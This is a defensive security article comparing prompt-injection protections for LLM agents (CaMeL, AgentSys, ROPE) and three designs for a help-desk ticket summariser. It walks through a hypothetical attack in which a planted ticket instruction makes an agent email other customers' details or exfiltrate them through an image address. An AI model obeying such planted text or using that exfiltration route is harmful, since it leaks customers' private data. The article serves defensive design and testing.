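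CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the older models completed only about half as many tasks with it. The newer models' completion rates fell much less, probably because they write better programs. CaMeL also added less protection to the newer models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, so in this test CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points without preventing any additional attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show CaMeL is unnecessary, because the test did not include attackers who adapt to the model. The case for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on which attacks have been tested.

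CaMeL also used about seven times as many tokens as an unprotected agent in the test by Wen and colleagues. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and protective prompts, because it writes longer programs. Developers also have to describe exactly what each tool returns, since the model writes the program before seeing any results.

### When one agent instructs another

In the multi-agent test, every attack that still worked under CaMeL succeeded at the point where one agent passed text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinating agent whose user asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator's program fetched the data, had it summarised, and pasted the summary into a request to a third agent, which handled the company's messages. That agent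 treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Each agent had its own CaMeL protection. The text lost its "untrusted" status only because the coordinator put it inside an instruction. A help desk could make the same mistake by pasting a ticket summary into another agent's instructions.

To fix this, the researchers give each agent separate inputs for the instruction and the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data keeps its tags when it moves between agents. No attacks succeeded after this change, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

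CaMeL's tracking can also miss the influence of a condition, as Garby, Gordon and Sands show in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). Suppose a program starts with a refund marked "not urgent" and changes this only if the ticket describes an emergency. If the ticket doesn't, the program skips the change and the value keeps its trusted tag, even though the customer's text decided the outcome. An attacker gains little from one yes-or-no value, but a company should not use such a value to authorise a payment.

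### The objection that agents need freedom to adapt

Companies buy agents partly because nobody can specify every step beforehand. An employee might ask an agent to find out why a customer can't log in. The agent finds that the account is locked, then that a payment failed, then that the bank replaced the customer's card. Each finding determines where the agent looks next, so a program written in advance would have to anticipate them all.

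Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such a change. The outside text in these tasks also includes helpful instructions, such as a notice to log in before paying, so a defence that ignores every instruction will fail.

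None of the four models in the main comparison completed any tasks with CaMeL, while GPT-4o completed 53.3% without it. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that protection is of little use when the agent completes no tasks. Software that refuses every tool call would also count as secure under Dongol's definition, so Dongol says developers must check separately whether the task gets done.

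Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion. They note that even an ordinary software error, such as a missing component, can break a fixed plan. They want agents to revise their plans as they work, with a second model checking the changes. To make that model harder to manipulate, the software would show it only short, structured descriptions of the proposed changes, not the outside text.

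The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same approach to them and notes that a planner can't predict how the screen will behave. A good plan therefore needs alternatives for unexpected windows and messages, but weaker models leave these alternatives out.

### Newer systems that allow more freedom

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent choose its next step as it goes. Before each tool call, the agent must declare the form of answer it expects, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent then reads the result and extracts those items. The main agent never sees the full text, and ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't properly structured data. If a worker tries to use a tool that changes something, a separate model must first approve the call.

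With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, and reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8%. When Wen and colleagues used an automated attacker that kept rewriting its failed attempts, the rate rose to 2.1%, and to 6.9% in the banking tasks. Those rates are still far below 30.7%, but AgentSys does not provide the firm guarantee that a fixed program does.

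AgentSys is weakest where fields contain text. A field meant for a name can also hold a sentence addressed to the main agent, and the code accepts it if the structure is correct. A ticket summary is one long text field, so AgentSys would give less protection to an agent that reads summaries than to one that receives only dates and order numbers.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent choose its own steps, but checks where important values came from. Before the agent sees any outside text, a model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. A refund, for instance, might be allowed only to a bank account listed in the company's payment records. Ordinary code then checks the account number against those records, and rejects a number that appears only in the ticket, however persuasive the message is.

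On AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without any protection. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. CaMeL completed no tasks, so these results suggest that checking values reduces usefulness less than fixing every step in advance.

A help desk would have to choose its trusted records carefully, because customers fill in many of them. As with the Salesforce leads, a rule that limits the agent to email addresses on record would not stop an attacker who had supplied one of those addresses.

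### How little freedom a summary needs

The objection about flexibility is strong for an agent that resolves tickets, but much weaker for one that only summarises them. Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents with full autonomy, and exclude those with predefined workflows. Summarising a ticket is a predefined workflow in which the software fetches one ticket, a model writes a few sentences, and the software displays them.

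A developer can write those steps once, in ordinary code. No model has to plan anything, which avoids CaMeL's planning failures and most of its extra cost. The model also needs no tools, because the software has already fetched the ticket. AgentDyn's results are therefore of little use in judging whether a company can protect a summariser at a reasonable price, and are more relevant when the same product also has to investigate the fault and issue the refund.

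Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building application-specific agents for much the same reason. A company that wants AI to both summarise and resolve tickets can keep the summariser separate from the agent that resolves them. It then has to trade security against flexibility only in the resolving agent.

### Why the summary can still be false

These designs all limit what a model can do, but a model can write a false summary without doing anything forbidden. It has to summarize the customer's text, so that text must influence the result. Code can't check whether three sentences fairly represent a forty-message dispute in the way it can check whether an email address is on a list.

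The researchers acknowledge this limit. Ma and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply. Dongol's proofs cover leaks but not cases where a planted instruction makes the agent do something wrong without revealing data. CaMeL can record that a claim came from the customer, but not whether the claim is true or whether the reading model reported it accurately.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use software that screens job applications to illustrate the problem. One model writes a template for the summary, with gaps for facts such as years of experience, and isolated models fill the gaps from each CV. An instruction planted in a CV never reaches the model that wrote the template, but it can still make an isolated model report twenty years of experience instead of two.

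A template reduces the damage planted instructions can do. If a ticket summary contains only a product name from the company's catalogue, a date and one of four requests (refund, replacement, repair or other), a customer can't use it to show staff a fake security warning or a link. But the date may be wrong, and an employee who needs to know why the customer is angry will have to open the ticket.

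The software can also require the model to quote the passage behind each statement, and ordinary code can confirm that the quotation is in the ticket. This exposes invented facts but not omissions, because if a summary leaves out a customer's threat of legal action, there is no quotation to check. Employees also have to read the quotations, and the more of them they check, the less time the summary saves.

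CaMeL's tags could in principle help staff see which statements come only from the customer. But a summary written from the whole ticket inherits the tags of everything in it, so every sentence would carry the same mix of tags. To make the tags useful, the software would have to summarize the customer's messages and the staff replies in separate model calls and show the two summaries side by side.

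## One ticket summariser built three ways

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances has 50,000 tickets in its help desk, and an attacker files ticket 50,001. It begins with a complaint about a leaking dishwasher, followed by a planted instruction worded like an internal procedure. The attacker claims that a recall check requires the names, addresses and phone numbers of other customers with the same fault, and tells the summariser to email the list to an outside address or put it in the web address of an image. An employee opens the ticket and clicks "Summarise".

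What happens next depends on how the company built its summariser. The company, the ticket and the odds below are invented.

| | Build A | Build B | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | All 50,001 tickets | All 50,001 tickets | One ticket, with secrets and unneeded personal data masked |
| Where its output can go | Emails, ticket replies, the employee's screen, and any website from which the screen loads images | The same places, but emails and replies need approval | A plain-text form that only staff can see |
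| What must fail for other customers' details to leak | The model obeys | The detector misses the instruction and the model obeys; for an email or reply, an employee also approves it | Another customer's data gets into the model's context, and then gets out of the staff page |
| What staff lose | Nothing | Time, to approvals and false alarms | Similar cases, drafted replies and automatic actions |

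Much of the guidance on such systems comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's latest advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

### Build A: an agent with a staff member's access

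The agent in Build A uses the employee's login, so it can search and read every ticket. It can also send email and reply to customers, and the help desk displays its answers with formatting and images. When it reads ticket 50,001, it treats the recall check as part of the job. It searches for leaking dishwashers, finds 200 tickets and emails the customers' details to the attacker, while still giving the employee a decent summary of the complaint.

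If the agent had no email tool, it could still leak data through an image address. At 100 characters per customer, an 8,000-character address could hold the details of 80 people.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a similar system, an assistant that summarises email through a plugin that can also send messages. It suggests a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. Any of these would stop the email to the attacker, but none would stop the image, because the employee's browser loads it without using the email tool. A separate OWASP entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, addresses the image by advising developers to encode the model's output so that code or formatting commands in it do not run.

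In OWASP's 2026 list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Yet according to Invicti, OWASP had widened improper output handling to cover programs that automatically fetch outside content, such as images. A company that works through the list from the top might remove the email tool promptly but leave image loading on for another year.

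OWASP also recommends rate limits, which reduce the damage without preventing a leak. If the agent could read only 20 tickets an hour, an attacker would need 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days, to copy all 50,000. That gives staff time to notice, but 20 customers' details could still leak in the first hour.

Staff would probably like Build A best, because it could show them that 200 other customers have reported the same leak and then draft the reply, but government advice is against it. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they recommend never giving an agent broad access to sensitive data and using agents only for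 low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Build A goes against the first recommendation, which is the easier one to follow. Taken literally, the second would keep agents out of most help desks, since tickets routinely contain personal data.

### Build B: the same access with more checks

In Build B, the agent keeps its access, but a detector checks each ticket first. The company also adds a strict written rule against passing on other customers' details, and an employee must approve every email and reply.

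Suppose the model in Build A obeys one such ticket in ten. In Build B, the detector misses one in ten, the model obeys one in 50 under the stricter rule, and the employee approves one harmful email in five. An attack by email then succeeds once in 10 × 50 × 5 = 2,500 attempts. An attack by image succeeds once in 500, because nobody has to approve an image. If the attacker files 500 tickets, the chance of at least one success is about 18% by email and 63% by image.

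That is far better than Build A, but the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which they probably don't. If the planted text sounds like a routine recall procedure, the detector is more likely to miss it, the model is more likely to follow it, and a busy employee is more likely to approve the result. An attacker who finds such a wording could succeed much more often than once in 500 attempts.

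The national agencies are cautious about these checks too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre repeats OWASP's warning that attackers can get around restrictions that exist only in the prompt, and advises combining such restrictions with other controls. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns companies about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* reports that the measures recommended by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, make attacks harder to carry out and less harmful but do not guarantee immunity.

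The BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, also jointly published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in May 2026. It recommends limiting a system's access rights and having people supervise critical decisions. Build B includes the supervision but has the same access rights as Build A, so a successful attack can expose just as many customers.

Build B makes more sense for an agent that also resolves tickets, because that agent needs some of these tools. Even then, the company should turn off images in the agent's answers, so the attacker loses the easier of the two routes.

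### Build C: one ticket and no tools

Build C takes useful features away from staff, so a manager may ask whether the attack is common enough to justify the loss. OWASP compared its experts' ranking with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Invicti reports that the experts ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies already work hard to prevent it.

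The databases may also miss many cases because they mainly list flaws in products. A leak from a summariser that a company built for itself would probably not appear. Even the PipeLeak and SalesBleed flaws in Salesforce's agents had no CVE number when researchers published them. The low count is therefore weak evidence that a help desk is safe.

Build C works like this:

1. The employee clicks "Summarise" on ticket 50,001, and the help desk passes that number to a short program.
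2. The program uses the employee's login to fetch the ticket, and copies the customer's messages and the public replies.
3. It masks secrets and unneeded personal data in the copy.
4. It sends the copy to a model without tools, along with a form to fill in.
5. It checks the answers and displays the form as plain text on a page that only staff can open.

The model still reads the planted instruction in step 4 and may still follow it. But it can't search for other customers, and their details aren't in its context. It might invent names and phone numbers, or put them in an image tag. The employee would then see a strange summary with the tag shown as plain text, and the attacker would receive nothing.

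The program must take the ticket number from the page the employee has open, never from the customer's text. If the customer writes "see also ticket 41,207", the program ignores it.

The choice of login matters less here than in Build A, because the model never has a login. *How to implement AI-assisted ticket summarization safely (accuracy + privacy)*, from the help desk software vendor Supportbench, recommends a dedicated service account with limited, read-only permissions. This makes the summariser's activity easy to identify in logs. But if the account can read every ticket, an employee allowed to see only one queue could use the summariser to read tickets in other queues. Fetching the ticket with the employee's own login prevents this.

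Zendesk's summariser recipe for developers is already close to Build C, but its script saves a local copy of the summary before posting it. The copy is useful for testing, but in daily use it would leave customer data in files outside the help desk's access controls.

Staff lose the most with this build. They can't ask the model follow-up questions or have it reply to the customer, and they have to read the internal notes themselves. An employee who wonders whether other dishwashers leak has to use the help desk's ordinary search. That might take a minute, but it keeps other customers' tickets away from a model that has read the attacker's text.

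### Why fixed choices are safer than free text

The form in Build C has four fields:

| Field | What the model may enter |
|---|---|
| Topic | Delivery, fault, billing, account access or other |
| Product | One of 40 entries from the company's catalogue |
| Request | Refund, replacement, repair, information or other |
| What happened | Up to 300 characters of text |

The first three fields have no room for links or instructions, and together they allow only 5 × 40 × 5 = 1,000 combinations. Even if a programming error put another customer's ten-digit phone number in the model's context, and the attacker could see these fields, one summary could reveal only about three digits. The attacker would need at least four summaries to get the whole number. By contrast, the text field could hold the full contact details of three people.

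Zendesk's recipe for sorting tickets requires the model to choose one of four labels (billing, technical issue, account access or general question) and return nothing else. Zendesk recommends this because software can easily process a single label, but the rule also limits what an attacker can make the model write.

The program has to enforce the list. If the model returns anything not on it, the program should show "unclear" and let the employee read the ticket. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly advises developers to check output against the expected format before passing it on.

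A fixed list is safe only if every entry is harmless. With a fixed list of all the company's customers, the model could reveal a name by choosing it. An "approved for refund" entry would let a customer influence a decision that should depend on the company's records.

Staff probably still need the text field, because "dishwasher, fault, replacement" leaves out that the leak has damaged the kitchen floor. The program can remove web addresses from this field, and the page should display the rest without turning any of it into a link. A heading such as "What the customer says" would remind staff that nobody has checked the claims.

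### Adding the customer's history

The employee handling the dishwasher complaint may want to know whether this customer has complained before. In Build A, the agent can search for earlier tickets, but the same search can find everyone else's. In Build C, the program can fetch the history instead:

1. It takes the customer's ID number from the ticket record. If the customer claims in a message to have a second account under another name, the program does not look it up.
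2. It checks that the author was signed in when writing the message. An email can carry a forged sender address, and an impostor's planted instruction should not share a context with the real customer's history.
3. It asks the database for the customer's last five tickets, using that customer's permissions, so a faulty query can't return tickets the customer may not see.

Fetching old tickets with the customer's permissions also keeps staff notes on those tickets out of the context. But a business customer may be allowed to see colleagues' tickets, so the program should fetch only tickets filed by the person who filed the current one.

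Some guidance on permissions is easy to misapply here. OWASP recommends carrying out a model's actions with the permissions of the user it is acting for. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the new list by the security company Citadelo, concludes that an agent should never be able to do more than the person asking it. Build A meets that condition, because the employee who asked for the summary is allowed to read all 50,001 tickets.

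The advice to run actions with the user's permissions works well for a chatbot that customers use themselves, because the person asking also writes the text. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives the same advice for phone apps, as opposed to using a broader administrative account. In a staff summariser, someone else wrote the ticket, so it is safer to follow the rule David C endorses and limit the model to the ticket author's permissions.

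The model often doesn't need the history. Ordinary code can count the earlier tickets and display a line such as "three previous tickets, two about this dishwasher, one refund in March" beside the summary. A planted instruction can't change that line, and staff can open the old tickets if they need more.

The program should not fetch similar tickets from other customers, even though they might contain the solution. Articles about known faults are a safer source if employees wrote them and left out customers' details.

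### Why redaction misses things

Masking protects secrets in the ticket itself. If a customer typed a password into the ticket, then without masking it would go to the company that runs the model and into the log, and might appear in the summary. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends removing or masking sensitive fields before data reaches the model, but software can't recognise every secret.

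Zendesk's *Automatically detecting sensitive information for redaction* describes a feature that looks for 12 types of personal data, including names, card numbers and passwords, in ticket comments and PDF attachments. The feature is part of a paid add-on and is off by default.

| What the ticket contains | What Zendesk's feature does |
|---|---|
| A date of birth described as one | Highlights it |
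| The same date on its own | Misses it |
| A card number in the subject line | Misses it |
| An email address in a comment from before the feature was on | Misses it |
| A bank account number in a PDF | Marks the whole file, and can remove only the whole file |
| An internal account number | Needs a pattern written by an administrator |

The redaction feature doesn't check the subject line, which is a particular problem because Zendesk tells developers to send the subject and description to the model when sorting tickets. The feature also misses older comments. This matters if the program adds a customer's history, since many of the 50,000 tickets may date from before the company turned the feature on.

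Administrators can add up to ten custom patterns. These work well for employee numbers, which follow a fixed format, but they miss a customer's statement that the alarm code is the year the house was built. A looser pattern finds more secrets but also removes harmless text, such as an order number that looks like a card number. Supportbench advises leaving error codes and product versions in place, because the summary is of little use without them.

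In June 2025, Zendesk introduced automatic redaction of personal data in comments, so employees no longer have to click on each item to redact it (Zendesk, 2025). But redaction changes the ticket itself, and staff may need the delivery address it removes. Build C masks personal data only in the copy sent to the model.

It can replace each item with a label. Zendesk describes using this method to prepare training data for one of its AI products, replacing an email address with EMAIL and a bank account number with IBAN. A summary could then leave out the customer's new email address but still mention that the customer gave one.

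The company can avoid many of these gaps by sending the model less data. If the program never copies the customer's profile or attachments into the prompt, no filter has to find the phone numbers in them. OWASP's 2026 list, as Invicti quotes it, advises developers to assume that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret".

### What logs can reveal

OWASP lists logging among the measures that limit damage but do not prevent it. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. He also suggests responding to failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

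The model in Build C has no tools, so any attempt to call one is worth investigating, and so is any answer that isn't on a field's list of allowed answers. One such answer may be an ordinary mistake, but ten in an afternoon on tickets from new email addresses suggest that someone is testing different wordings of a planted instruction.

For each summary, the log should contain:

- the employee, the ticket number and the time
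- the model's name and version
- the masked copy exactly as the program sent it
- the model's answer before the program checked or displayed it
- any values the program rejected

The model's original answer is important because it shows the address of an image that carries data, even if the image is invisible on the page. Supportbench recommends a log that software can only add entries to, so that nobody can quietly change or delete old ones.

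Logs can leak too, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns. In Build A, a full log would contain other customers' details from every search. In Build C, each entry contains one masked ticket, plus any secrets the masking missed. The company should limit who can read the log and delete old entries on a schedule. It should also be careful about having an AI agent search the log for attacks, because the log still contains the planted instructions.

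The company should also monitor changes to its settings. Datadog's *Zendesk Automatic Redaction is disabled* describes an alert triggered when someone turns off Zendesk's older feature for redacting card numbers. The person may have a good reason, since Zendesk advises against using it with the newer redaction suggestions. But someone should check that the newer feature is on and covers card numbers.

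### Testing with planted tickets

Radware's *OWASP Top 10 LLM* recommends testing applications with indirect prompt injections. For a ticket summariser, the company can create an imaginary customer with a phone number that appears nowhere else, file test tickets containing planted instructions to reveal that number, and search the summaries, outgoing emails and logs for it. The first tests of Builds A and B should use a separate copy of the help desk with invented data, because an agent that follows the planted instructions could otherwise send out real customers' details.

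A good test result is weaker evidence of safety for Builds A and B than for Build C. Suppose none of 300 test tickets makes Build B reveal the number. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. An attacker might also use wordings the company never tried.

In Build C, the company can check the model's input as well as its answers. The imaginary customer's number should not be in the masked copy, regardless of the planted instruction. If the number is there, the program has a fault, even if the model didn't repeat it. One test can't cover every path through the program, so the company should also test merged tickets, forwarded emails and customers with two accounts.

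Other test tickets can check different parts of the system:

- **Images.** A planted instruction asks for an image from a server the company owns, and the tester checks that server's log, as in the test of Rovo's web setting.
- **Redaction.** The tester puts invented passwords in the subject, a message and an attachment, then looks for them in the masked copy.
- **False claims.** A customer's message contains a forged staff reply that approves a refund. The tester checks whether the summary presents it as a fact.
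- **Ordinary demands.** An angry but honest customer asks for several things at once. This shows whether the protections have made the summary useless.

The company should rerun the tests after every change to the model, the form or the help desk, because an update can unintentionally weaken the summariser by restoring images or adding a field.

### What can still go wrong in Build C

A customer can still make the summary false, and an employee who believes it may send data or goods. The text field might contain a false claim that a supervisor promised a replacement dishwasher. OWASP's experts ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or software rely on, near the bottom of their list, but Invicti reports that it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP now recommends checking claims before acting on them, according to Citadelo. On a help desk, this means looking up the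 promise in the company's records before sending the dishwasher.

The ticket itself may contain other people's data. A customer may forward a long email thread that includes neighbours' phone numbers, or an employee may have pasted the wrong person's details into a reply. If the masking misses these details, the model can repeat them in the summary. The attacker can't open that page, but an employee might copy the summary into an email.

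The company may also undo Build C gradually. A developer adds a panel of similar tickets to help new staff and lets the model read it, which puts other customers' data in the context. A year later, another developer adds a button that copies the summary into a reply. Each change is useful and looks harmless on its own, but together they let the attacker behind ticket 50,001 get other customers' details if an employee clicks the button without reading the text.
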